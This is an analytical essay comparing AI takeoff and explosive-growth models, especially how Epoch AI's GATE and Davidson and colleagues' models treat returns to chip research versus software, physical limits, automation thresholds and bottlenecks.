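Epoch AI based its value of λ on data from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who also worked on GATE, compared ways of fitting the law of motion to data, with Stockfish as one case. They tracked how the computation Stockfish needed to play at a given level fell between 2013 and 2024. According to *GATE*, this work gave a λ of about 0.4 for human labour. Epoch AI used that figure for both software and chips because Stockfish had by far the best data.

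Even good data on a chess engine may not reveal much about semiconductors, because programmers can test a change to Stockfish without building a factory. λ is hard to measure even for software. Erdil and colleagues warn that researchers often can't find any measure of research input that fits the data significantly better than a λ of zero, which would mean that effort has no effect. They also point out that it's unclear whether to count only the effort of people working on the leading chess programs or that of everyone who works on game-playing software. *GATE* partly acknowledges the problem by describing its λ as only weakly based on the chess result.

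Epoch AI then multiplied 0.4 by 0.35 to convert labour into money. The 0.35 means that 1% more research spending buys about 0.35% more research labour. *GATE* gives no source for this figure, but the documentation describes it as a correction for price effects. When companies compete for a limited number of chip engineers, part of any new budget goes into higher pay.

Multiplying the two numbers gives λ = 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Doubling the research budget buys about 27% more research labour, which raises the growth rate of H by only 10%, from 27.5% to about 30% a year. With Davidson's λ of ⅔, doubling research input would raise the growth rate by 59%. In GATE, even a hundredfold increase in spending doesn't quite double it.

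For φ, Epoch AI divided 0.4, the value of λ before the correction for prices, by Davidson's r of 5.2 and got 0.0769. But the equation in the model uses the corrected λ, so the ratio is:

r = 0.14 / 0.0769 = 1.82

This is 35% of Davidson's value, because the correction for prices reduced λ but did not change φ. The ranges in the table are much wider than Davidson's, and combining their extremes gives values of r from 0.06 to 100.

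The starting budget of $100 billion is a rough extrapolation. Intel spent $17.5 billion on research in 2022, more than any other company on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI assumed that about 100 firms do significant chip research, and that the second-largest budget is half of Intel's, the third-largest is a third of Intel's, and so on. This adds up to about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up. The same assumption predicts $40 billion for the top five firms, fairly close to the roughly $37 billion that the five companies on the list spent.

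The size of the starting budget doesn't affect the initial rate of progress, because Epoch AI chose θ so that H grows 27.5% a year at that level of spending, but it does affect how much spending can increase. At $100 billion, chip research takes less than 0.1% of world output, so the planner could increase it many times over. A tenfold increase would raise the growth of H to about 38% a year.

### Does the discount count the same loss twice?

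Some correction for prices is reasonable. As Erdil and colleagues argue, doubling the budget of a field that already spends a lot doesn't necessarily double the research. New recruits may also be less productive than existing researchers.

Davidson's 5.2 was already a return on money, since it came from inflation-adjusted research spending, and Epoch AI's documentation describes it the same way. If some of that spending went into higher pay between 2006 and 2022, it bought less progress, and the 5.2 already reflects this. Taking off another 65% therefore counts the loss twice. To keep Davidson's return on money, Epoch AI would have had to divide the corrected λ by 5.2, which gives a φ of 0.027. This objection is an inference from the published numbers, and neither *GATE* nor the two published reviews raise it.

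Past progress gives a rough test of the r of 1.82. Davidson's GPU estimate uses research input growth of 5.4% a year. With this r, that growth would lead in the long run to progress of about 10% a year, roughly a third of the 28% a year by which GPUs improved.

This doesn't prove that 1.82 is wrong, because GATE's law takes many decades to settle at its long-run rate when λ and φ are so small. Suppose chips were improving by 31% a year in 2006 and research spending then grew 5.4% a year. Under GATE's law, progress would have slowed only to about 25% by 2022, for an average of 28%. On this account, most of the recent progress is left over from a time when chips were easier to improve, and it will fade unless spending rises much faster. That's possible, since FLOP per dollar grew much faster before 2008. But Davidson explains the past differently, and the calculation that produced 5.2 doesn't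 support this explanation.

The discount could also be partly right if Davidson's spending data had been adjusted for wages. The data came from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Erdil and colleagues note that this study divides research spending by researchers' wages, which turns dollars into something closer to a headcount. If the semiconductor figures were adjusted this way, 5.2 would be a return on labour, and converting it to a return on money would require a discount, though probably a small one. If researchers' pay rose 2% a year faster than prices, spending grew 7.4% a year instead of 5.4%, and the return on money was about 3.8. For the return to be as low as 1.82, spending would have had to grow more than 15% a year, nearly three times as fast as the amount of research it paid for.

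Epoch AI could best defend its low estimate as cautious. *GATE* lets users lower λ for more conservative results if they believe that human researchers will remain a bottleneck. A takeoff could multiply research budgets within a few years, and such a surge would probably raise salaries more than the gradual growth in Davidson's data did. This is a good argument for a low λ, which controls the immediate response to extra money, but a much weaker one for a low r. Epoch AI could have reduced φ in the same proportion as λ, which would have kept the weak response to a surge without changing the long-run return. The appendix also presents 0.14 as a central estimate, not a deliberately pessimistic one.

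The online documentation uses this other combination, with defaults of 0.14 for λ and 5.2 for hardware returns, which imply a φ of about 0.027. The paper's scaling constant, θ, shows that its calibration used the higher φ. The stated formula gives θ = 0.192 with a φ of 0.0769, but 0.024 with a φ of 0.027. The published appendix therefore uses hardware returns of 1.82, while the interactive model may use 5.2, so anyone citing a GATE result would need to check which version produced it.

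### The physical ceiling

GATE caps H at 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above its starting value. Λ is the fraction of those five orders of magnitude that remains. Each tenfold improvement in chips therefore removes a fifth of the original growth rate, on top of the slowdown from φ. Davidson's method instead lowers r as chips improve.

The ceiling comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The paper estimates the least energy that a chip built with CMOS, the transistor technology in today's processors, could use for one operation on 4-bit numbers. Some AI systems can work with this very coarse number format.

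They began with the energy needed to switch a transistor. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, called Landauer's limit, but a reliable transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. They assumed that each operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, which gave a range of about 3 × 10^14 to 10^18 operations per joule. They then added the energy lost in charging the wires between transistors, which probably accounts for most of the power today's chips use, and the energy lost to current leaking through transistors at rest. Their combined estimate of the maximum efficiency was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, roughly 200 times better than current processors. Energy efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace chips would reach this maximum in about 20 years.

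Epoch AI converted this into computation per dollar with a method from Davidson. It assumed the price of electricity would fall from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 1 cent, so a dollar would buy 360 million joules. At about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, a dollar pays for roughly 10^24 operations. Spreading these over a chip's ten-year life gives roughly 10^23 operations a year.

A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency is 2.3 orders of magnitude, so other factors account for more than half of the distance to the ceiling. Cheaper electricity adds one order of magnitude, although chip research has little effect on the price of power. A change of number format adds another 1.2. The starting value of 10^18 is based on the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, as the figures in Ho and colleagues show, while the ceiling is for 4-bit numbers. *GATE* calculates that the energy limit is about 16 times lower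 at 16 bits, but doesn't use this figure for the ceiling. Switching to a coarser format is a real gain where AI systems still work well with it, but developers can't repeat it many times.

The remainder comes from treating electricity as the only cost. At today's prices, an H100 costs several times as much as the electricity it would use in ten years, so chips would have to become very cheap for this to be a good approximation. Epoch AI acknowledges that other bottlenecks could stop progress earlier and allows two orders of magnitude of error in either direction.

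The ceiling and φ both slow growth well before chips approach the ceiling. Suppose research spending stays constant until chips have improved by 2.5 orders of magnitude, or about 300-fold, which is halfway to the ceiling. Λ has then fallen to 0.5, which halves growth. The increased difficulty of progress, H^(−0.0769), divides growth by a further 1.56. Growth in H therefore falls from 27.5% a year to about 9%. Reaching this point takes about 37 years, compared with 21 if growth had stayed at 27.5%. If the ceiling is at the low or high end of Epoch AI's range, growth at this point is about 3% or 11%, respectively.

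In GATE's published calibration, more spending can delay the slowdown in chip progress but can't prevent it. To offset the effect of φ alone, the planner would need to spend about 24 times as much on chip research, or $2.4 trillion a year. If r were 5.2, a threefold increase would be enough. To offset the ceiling as well, with λ at 0.14, the planner would have to raise research spending about 3,300-fold, to roughly three times world economic output.

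The early slowdown depends on the shape that Epoch AI chose for Λ. Golub asked how much the model's conclusions would change if its exponential trends were the early part of logistic curves, the S-shaped curves that look exponential until they near a limit. GATE's chips already follow an S-shaped path, but it slows much sooner than a logistic curve would. On a logistic curve with the same ceiling, the limit would have reduced growth by less than 1% at the halfway point, and H would still be growing almost 18% a year. Ho and colleagues estimated where the limit lies, but their estimate doesn't determine how soon it would begin to slow chipmakers' progress.

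## Explosive-growth models: one parameter for the economy, or one for chips

Older analyses of explosive growth treat technology as a single quantity, the general productivity of the economy, and treat chips as one more kind of capital. Returns to research are about 0.32 in general, compared with 5 for chips. The simplest argument for explosive growth works with either number because it assumes that AI can do all human work. When AI does only part of the work, using a separate value for returns to chip research can determine whether growth becomes explosive.

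### When machines can replace all labour

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considered whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which makes this look unlikely. But over the past 10,000 years, growth in world output has sped up greatly. Davidson explained both facts with the same theory. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then, during the demographic transition, people in richer countries had smaller families, so extra output no longer led to more people.

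Population figures show the acceleration. According to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), the world's population took roughly 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, 660 years to reach 800 million, 140 to reach 1.6 billion, 60 to reach 3.2 billion and 40 to reach 6.4 billion.

AI could restart this loop, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI workers even if it can't turn that output into extra people. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson gave a probability of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100.

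In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they defined similarly, as growth about ten times as fast as today's. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to settle the question, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. But they didn't think anyone could be highly confident of it yet. They were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, whether physical bottlenecks would hold back production, how much superhuman abilities would be worth and how quickly automation could happen.

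Both analyses rely on increasing returns to scale, as GATE does under full automation. Once machines can do all the labour, reinvestment alone would keep the economy growing at a steady rate, and improving technology makes each doubling faster than the last.

The returns needed for this are tiny. The usual estimate for the whole economy comes from Bloom and colleagues' study, which also supplied Davidson's data on chip research. It implies a φ of about 3.1 and, with λ = 1, an r of 0.32, so doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25% in the long run. With an r of 5, the same doubling makes chips 32 times as cost-effective.

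Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derived a condition that makes it clear why such low returns can be enough. In an economy with one technology, growth keeps accelerating if:

response of research to extra capital > labour's share of production × φ

They put the response of research to capital at 0.1 and labour's share (its weight in the equation for output) at 0.6, and here they used a slightly higher φ of 3.4. The right-hand side is then about 2, so the response is about twenty times too weak for explosive growth in today's economy. Automating production shrinks labour's share. When AI does all the work in production, that share and the right-hand side are both zero, whatever the value of φ. Even very poor returns to research are then enough for explosive growth, so the argument doesn't need a separate parameter for chips.

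As in GATE, the size of the return does matter if production also depends on a fixed resource such as land. If land has a weight of 10% in production, doubling everything else raises output by only 87%, and better technology has to make up the difference. If AI does all the work in production and research, growth accelerates when r for the economy exceeds the weight of the fixed resource. An r of 0.32 is enough if that weight is below 32%. By this standard, Erdil and Besiroglu's worry about physical bottlenecks is more serious than the worry that ideas are getting harder to find.

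Trammell and Korinek reached a compatible conclusion in a review of what full automation would do to the economy. They found that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

However, the argument applies to an economy in which AI has already replaced people. It gives little information about the earlier years, when AI does a fifth or a half of the work, which are the years takeoff models are meant to describe. It also leaves out the fall in the price of AI labour as chips improve, which an equation with a single level of technology doesn't capture.

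### A network of research sectors

The working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) presents a model in which chips have their own technology, with separate research sectors for software, chips and general technology. "Explosive" has a stricter meaning here than in Davidson's earlier report: the growth rate keeps rising until, in the equations, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

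Progress in one sector aids progress in the others. Better chips help AI researchers develop better algorithms, and better algorithms help engineers design chips. Davidson and colleagues give the example of AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that learned to arrange the components of a chip. Google has reportedly used it for a growing share of the layout in every new generation of its AI chips since 2020.

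They begin with a small model of two sectors that have no other source of growth. Suppose a 1% improvement in chips speeds up software progress by a%, and a 1% improvement in software speeds up chip progress by b%. With diminishing returns in both sectors, their explosion condition simplifies to:

a × b > φ for software × φ for chips

They estimate φ at about 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, so a × b has to exceed 0.2. Values of 0.45 for both a and b would be just enough. If chip progress became harder as quickly as software progress does, a × b would have to exceed 1. Because φ for chips is so low, fairly weak links between the sectors can be enough for an explosion.

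In the full model, the sectors affect one another only through AI labour, which depends on software quality, chip quality and the amount of money invested in chips. AI does a fraction f of the tasks in each sector, and people do the rest. The condition for explosive growth follows from four relationships between growth rates.

First, a constant share of output goes into chips. AI labour therefore grows at the combined rate of output, chip efficiency and software efficiency:

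growth of AI labour = growth of output + growth of H + growth of software

Second, chip efficiency grows r times as fast as research input, where r is the value for chips. AI does a fraction f of chip research, so growth in AI labour adds f × r times its own rate to the growth rate of chip efficiency. Growth in the number of human researchers adds more.

Third, the same is true of software, with its own f and r.

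Fourth, AI labour raises output in two ways. It does a fraction f of the work in production, and it does part of the general research that raises productivity. The second effect is 0.53, the return on general research (0.32) divided by labour's share of production (0.6). The division accounts for reinvestment, because higher productivity raises output, which pays for more capital, which raises output again.

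Substituting the last three relationships into the first gives the growth of AI labour as a multiple of itself, plus a contribution from people. The multiple is:

f(production) + r(software) × f(software) + r(chips) × f(chips) + 0.53 × f(general research)

If this sum is 0.5, 1% growth in AI labour leads to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The total converges to 2%, and the economy settles at a steady growth rate. Growth is explosive if the sum is greater than 1, because each round is then larger than the last and no steady rate exists.

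With the values in the January 2026 draft, it becomes:

f(production) + 1 × f(software) + 5 × f(chips) + 0.53 × f(general research) > 1

The value of 5 for chips again comes from Bloom and colleagues' study, in which semiconductors had the smallest φ of any sector, at 0.2. With no penalty for parallel research, r is 1/0.2, or 5. The value of about 1 for software is rounded from Erdil and colleagues' earlier estimates of 0.83 to 1.3 for chess engines and other software. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that none of those estimates comes from frontier AI research. They also cite an attempt to measure r directly for that research, which gave 1.2 to 1.8.

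The condition can also be read as automation offsetting diminishing returns. When λ = 1, having AI do a fraction f of a field's research effectively lowers φ by f in the growth law. For chips, φ is 0.2, so automating 20% of the research brings it to zero. For software, φ is about 1, so all the research must be automated. For general technology, φ is about 3.1, and even full automation lowers it only to about 2.1.

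### What the chip term adds

Davidson and colleagues calculated how much automation explosive growth would require if AI did the same share of tasks in every sector it worked in. The January draft gives these results:

| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Software research | About 100% |
| Chip research | 20% |
| Software research and production | 50% |
| Chip research and production | 17% |
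| Software research, chip research and production | 14% |
| All of these and general research | 13% |

The thresholds are lower when AI works on chip research. At the 13% threshold, the chip term accounts for about two-thirds of the sum. Removing that term alone raises the threshold to about 40%. If software is also held fixed, the model again has one technology for the whole economy, and the threshold is 65%. Using GATE's published r of 1.82 for chips would raise the 13% threshold to about 23%.

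In a model with a single parameter for technology, explosive growth is a distant possibility that depends on AI doing most human work, but modest automation could be enough if chips have a separate parameter. That automation would matter most at semiconductor companies. Davidson and colleagues conclude that governments should pay attention to how concentrated chip research is among companies and countries.

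Giving a fixed resource a weight of 10% in production raises the threshold only from 13% to 14%. The fixed resource weakens the loop through ordinary output, but AI can improve chips and software as before.

The effects of automation also arrive late. Davidson and colleagues found that 8% automation across the economy is enough to double its long-run growth rate, and that at 13% there is no steady growth rate. This happens because the contribution from people is multiplied by 1/(1 − sum), which rises from 2.5 at 8% automation, where the sum is about 0.6, to 10 at 12%, where the sum is 0.9. An economy could therefore be close to the threshold while its growth still looked fairly ordinary, particularly since growth takes time to adjust to its new long-run rate.

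### A singularity within six years

In the working paper, Davidson and colleagues also used recent trends in AI progress to simulate a case where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Modeled output becomes infinite within six years.

The January values help explain why such a small amount of automation outside software matters. Fully automated software research, with a return of about 1, brings the sum to about 1, which is the threshold. The 5% automation outside software adds 0.05 × (5 + 1 + 0.53), or about 0.33, and 0.25 of that comes from chip research. If the return to software research is 0.83, the lowest estimate, growth is explosive only with the contribution from chip research, which raises the sum from 0.91 to 1.16. If the return is 1.3, the sum is above 1 even without chip research.

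The condition determines whether growth explodes, not how soon. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, that output may take many decades to diverge when the loops are only just strong enough (a sum slightly above 1). They describe the six-year figure as an illustrative "back-of-the-envelope calibration" that ignores bottlenecks.

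In their draft, Davidson and colleagues interpret the threshold as the start of a temporary acceleration that ends when physical or other limits take hold, so they do not expect infinite output. Ord argues that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest. He also describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. An economy on such a path could grow extraordinarily fast without meeting Davidson and colleagues' condition.

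The return of 5 for chips has stayed the same, though much else in the work has changed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) had already included it, with the same numerical condition, in the slides for an April 2025 talk, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* The January 2026 draft set bottlenecks aside and had no simulation. The working paper added the six-year result and an analysis of bottlenecks. For software returns, the later column cites a study of language models instead of the work on chess engines.

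The column also says that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in goods production. In the draft, it does five times as much as automating a task in production and about ten times as much as automating one in general research. The column's overall threshold is still 13%, which fits a ratio of five. A ratio of ten would lower the threshold to 8% if the other values stayed the same, so the column's figure of ten is probably the comparison with general research.

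This condition treats the return of 5 as constant and, unlike the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, has no physical ceiling for chips. Davidson and colleagues note in the draft that the industry already describes its most advanced chips as having features of about 2 nanometres, and that further shrinking may soon become impossible. They still consider constant returns a reasonable approximation in the short run. The 2025 slides support this with a check on Moore's law, which found no sign that returns had fallen over time. Davidson's earlier calculation, however, used FLOP per dollar and found that r fell from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade. Both findings could be correct, since Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, but FLOP per dollar is closer to what an AI developer pays for.

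### Forethought's estimate for chip technology

A return of 5 also assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. In the network model, chip research uses human and AI labour but no laboratory equipment. The note that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill published at Forethought in March 2025 corrects for this in a short calculation of how chip technology would respond to AI researchers:

- They start with an r of about 5, from Davidson's 2023 work, which covers all the inputs to chip research.
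- They assume that thinking accounts for 60% of those inputs. Doubling the researchers alone then gives an r of about 3.
- They double this to about 6, because better chips allow developers to train more capable AI as well as run more copies of it.
- They lower it to about 4, because r should fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.
- They lower it again by an unstated amount, out of respect for experts who think that current chip technology is approaching its limits.

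They conclude that r is "comfortably above 1" and give a probability of about 65% that chip technology could sustain accelerating progress without help from software or growing chip production. They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

The second and third steps nearly cancel out, and the network model omits both. It ignores equipment, which makes its chip loop too strong, and training, which makes the loop too weak. After both corrections, the note's value is 6, close to the model's 5. The equipment correction is the more reliable of the two, because accounts give at least a rough measure of thinking's share of chip research, and Davidson's earlier choice of 70% would have changed the result only from 3 to 3.5. The training correction, which doubles r, depends on how much more useful an AI system becomes when developers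 train it with more computation. Davidson had estimated that doubling the training computation multiplies the output from each operation by two to four. The note uses the low end, so the effect could be larger, but if extra training stopped improving AI's research ability, r would fall back to 3 before the other reductions.

A 35% chance of failure is large for an estimate that starts at 5. In 2023, the low end of Davidson's range for r was 4.3. Multiplying that by 60% gives 2.6, still well above the threshold. Most of the doubt in the note must therefore come from the limits of silicon, the fall in returns over time, or the possibility that extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, rather than from the historical data. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill mention the last possibility as a reason several loops might fail together.

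The note treats making chips as a separate loop from designing them. Chip technology covers the thinking done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which AI could take over once it is capable enough. Making more chips also takes physical work, so the chip-making loop needs robots to build and run chip factories. If robots can do this, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and r is already about 1. Any improvement in robot technology raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. They give this loop a probability of about 80%.

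This is the economy-wide argument applied to one industry. Like the original, it depends much more on full automation than on the value of r for chips. The network model handles it the same way, through its production term, and has no separate term for chip factories.

The note's probabilities for the three loops, alone and together, are:

| Feedback loops | Chance of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
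| Software | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About 65% |
| Chip production | About 80% |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% |
| All three | About 90% |

When loops work together, their r values add, as they do in the network model when every f is 1. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, at least one would succeed about 82% of the time, not counting cases where the two are strong enough only in combination. The 75% figure therefore implies that they tend to succeed or fail together. All these estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

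### Tasks that resist automation

Economists' main objection to these models concerns the tasks that AI can't do. If an economy needs every task, a surplus of some doesn't make up for a shortage of others. In Davidson and colleagues' own example, an AI that could make unlimited left shoes couldn't produce more pairs than there were right shoes.

The condition for explosive growth assumes that this problem does not arise. It is based on Cobb–Douglas equations, like Davidson's simplified one for chip research, in which more AI labour always increases research output. If AI does 20% of research tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies total research output by about four, and each further thousandfold increase does the same, without limit. The model can therefore produce explosive growth even when people still do most of the work.

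With stricter limits on substitution, the same amount of automation has a much smaller effect. In GATE's example from the previous section, unlimited labour for a third of all tasks raises output only 2.25-fold. If research works the same way, unlimited AI labour for 20% of research tasks would raise research by at most 56%, even after the people who used to do those tasks had moved to the others. A high r still makes this valuable. If research stays 56% above its old path, chips eventually become about nine times as cost-effective as they would otherwise have been when r is 5, but only a little over twice as cost-effective when r is 1.82. In both cases, the gain happens only once, takes decades to arrive in full, and doesn't lead to an explosion.

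Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti made a version of this objection in a 2026 paper on how weak links restrain growth. As Davidson and colleagues summarise it, each additional AI worker becomes less useful as their number grows, because output depends increasingly on tasks that only people can do. The growth caused by AI then gradually fades. In the network model, the weights on AI labour would shrink as AI labour becomes abundant, so a sum above 1 today could soon fall below 1.

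Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important, but they added a reply in the working paper that automation keeps expanding to new tasks. If AI takes over these tasks quickly enough, the remaining human tasks never hold back growth enough to prevent an explosion.

This reply is sound, but it requires a lot of automation. In the version of the example with limited substitution, halving the share of research tasks people do lets research quadruple at most. If that share halves every two years, research can quadruple every two years, which is a very fast but steady rate. Growth can keep accelerating only if the human share falls ever faster or reaches zero. In that case, the low threshold of 13% means little, and the forecast depends mainly on how fast AI learns the remaining tasks. The 2025 slides list this among the subjects the model doesn't cover. The share of tasks AI can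 do is set outside the model, so better chips don't increase it.

The same slides give two reasons to think that bottlenecks might be mild. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so a shortage of computation need not hold back software research. And a 2024 study by Aum and Shin found that software and labour are substitutes rather than complements. The first reason applies more to software than to hardware, because a better algorithm doesn't give a chip company twice as many clean rooms or test wafers.

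The slides also include an objection from history. Tractors produced more food, which supported more people, who could build better tractors, yet automating farming didn't lead to an economic explosion. Davidson and colleagues suggest that perhaps it did put the economy on a path towards one. If not, they attribute the lack of an explosion to stronger diminishing returns than those in software and chips, or to bottlenecks that their model doesn't include. The first explanation is hard to test. Stronger diminishing returns would fit the data they use, since r is 0.32 for the economy, compared with 5 for chips. But tractors also left people with plenty of work that machines couldn't do, which is Jones and Tonetti's point.

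Chip research is particularly exposed to these bottlenecks. In the January draft, Davidson and colleagues consider a period in which AI is excellent at designing and testing chips but can't carry out the physical experiments that new designs require. Until robots improve, the pace of hardware progress would depend on the number of human experimenters. The slides also leave out the time it takes to build factories and the extra cost of expanding quickly, both of which slow the use of new chip designs. These omissions matter more for the chip term than for any other because its weight of 5 lowers the threshold from 40% to 13%.

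AI researchers might also get better returns than people did. The historical estimates come from human research, and Davidson and colleagues assume that the same values apply to AI. They cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that the average quality of researchers falls as a larger share of the population goes into research. Copies of an AI system would all be equally good, so doubling their number could achieve more than doubling a human workforce did. That would raise r for every research sector, but it wouldn't help with experiments that AI can't yet perform.

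## Software-focused forecasts: chips improve too slowly to matter

Many recent takeoff forecasts have no parameter for hardware research returns. They describe a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms and training data behind their successors while the chips stay the same. The case for leaving out chip research is that a better chip may take more than a year to reach data centres in large numbers, and the fastest takeoffs would be nearly over by then. A developer can use a better algorithm within months or even days.

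In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI could become far more capable on existing chips. The argument began as a reply to sceptics who doubted that AI progress could become extremely fast, because it would have to wait for new chips and factories.

### Fixed, on trend or left out

Eth and Davidson hold hardware constant by definition, to find out whether software alone could produce an explosion. They expect hardware to keep growing in practice, which would make an explosion more likely than their analysis implies.

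In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned this into a simulation. It starts when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Computation then stays constant, an assumption they call conservative. At the start, software progress jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. Later progress depends on the returns to software research, r, for which they use a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

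They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. They attribute half of recent progress to computation, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also hold computation fixed in their basic model. An extended version lets AI raise income, which pays for more chips. The only version they fitted to data leaves out this loop, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. They list a separate hardware research sector among their plans for future work.

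Other forecasts set the growth rate of computation in advance. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for very rapid AI progress, projects that the world's AI computation will grow 2.25-fold a year through December 2027. The leading company's share also grows 1.5-fold a year, so its computation grows about 3.4-fold a year. The AI Futures Model, which forecasters behind that scenario released in December 2025, likewise takes growth in computation as an input. In that model, AI first automates coding and then the choice of research directions, but never speeds up chip research.

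These forecasts also cover a different period from Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, whereas Davidson and Houlden started from when AI can do all AI research. Chip research could be too slow to affect the year after AI reaches that second stage and still have a large effect on the years before it.

### From a research idea to a running chip

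Suppose AI systems take over chip research today. Their work has to pass through four stages before it gives them more computation:

1. Research can take anything from months to decades. Ord gives decades for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips. AI can speed up the thinking, but experiments on new materials and machines take physical time.
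2. Design is faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts most work on chip technology in the range of months, with chip design at companies such as Nvidia well ahead of research on chip-making machines. Factories can often start printing a new design without delay.
3. Fabrication takes longer. Forethought estimates that it takes months to fit new technology into existing factories and many months to print a stock of new chips. If the technology needs new machines, someone has to build and install those first. A new factory takes years.
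4. Installation is gradual, because a better design improves only new chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, about 70% of capacity is less than a year old, so the delay is fairly short. If spending on chips stayed flat, GATE's replacement rate would take 2.3 years to bring half of the benefit.

The quickest way to improve chips is with a new design that existing factories can make. Even then, the new chips might take a year or more to provide most of the computation in use. Progress that depends on new lithography machines would take much longer.

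Software has a shorter development cycle than chips. Training a leading model takes about three months, and developers can improve a finished model through fine-tuning or better tools in much less time. Ord notes that an AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but he expects the gains from scaffolds alone to run out quickly.

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast software could improve if AI did all the research. They started from an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. With their values for λ and φ, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so after about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast and software is roughly 500 times as efficient as at the start.

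On the same path, software is about 13 times as efficient after one year, and the next doubling takes about seven weeks. If the first AI-designed chips arrive then and are twice as good as the old ones, a year of work on chips has produced the same gain as the next seven weeks of software progress. At Davidson's historical rate of 28% a year, chip progress would multiply computation per dollar by only 1.5 over the 17 months. Even at the 88% a year that Davidson forecast for a period of heavy investment, it would multiply it by 3.5.

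This calculation leaves out shortages of computation and data, and it depends on software returns (r) staying above 1. It uses estimates of r for three areas of AI research. In two of them, the 90% interval includes values below 1, at which software progress would slow down.

Physical delays also limit how much AI-driven chip improvement can accelerate. Ord describes a simple model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if making a new generation of chips always takes at least a year, the third and all later doublings also take a year. Chip speed then doubles annually, which is very fast by historical standards, but the doubling time no longer shrinks.

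The delays in making chips might shrink as AI improves. Forethought considers it plausible that a large software explosion comes first and produces AI that can greatly shorten them. Chip progress would then start quickly, but after most of the software gains. Forethought also expects AI to automate software research before chip research, partly because AI companies have detailed data on their own work. Chip engineers work at other companies, often pass on their knowledge from person to person, and have to test their ideas in the physical world.

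### Why higher returns don't put chips first

Davidson's model and the sources behind GATE put research returns (r) near 5.2 for chips and near 1.25 for software. It seems odd that software leads in most fast scenarios with only a quarter of the returns.

Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure effort. Chan and colleagues point out that the chip estimates use research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. The software estimates they use count only labour, which gives a lower r. Forethought's adjustment for this, described in the previous section, lowers the chip figure from about 5 to about 3, which still leaves chips with higher returns than software.

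Effort in the two fields has grown at very different rates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that inputs to AI software research, including staff and computation for experiments, have roughly tripled each year, and so has software efficiency. That gives an r of about 1. Cumulative research input for chips grew only 5.4% a year in the data behind Davidson's estimate. Multiplying r by the growth of research input gives these continuous growth rates:

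- software: 1 × 110% = 110% a year
- chips: 5.2 × 5.4% = 28% a year

Software therefore improved about four times as fast as chips, even though its returns to research were about a fifth as large. If AI labour raised effort in both fields at the same rate for long enough, chips would improve faster. Takeoff might not last that long, because cumulative research input responds slowly to a surge in effort.

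Software also starts out improving faster. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, there are no manufacturing delays, and progress begins at its historical rate. With Davidson's values for chips (λ = 1, φ = 0.19), each doubling takes 57% as long as the last, so the chip loop accelerates more with each doubling than Chan and colleagues' software loop does. But the first doubling takes two and a half years for chips, compared with 4.5 months for software. Chip progress becomes ten times as fast after about five years, and software progress after about a year and a half. An initial jump in research effort would shorten both times.

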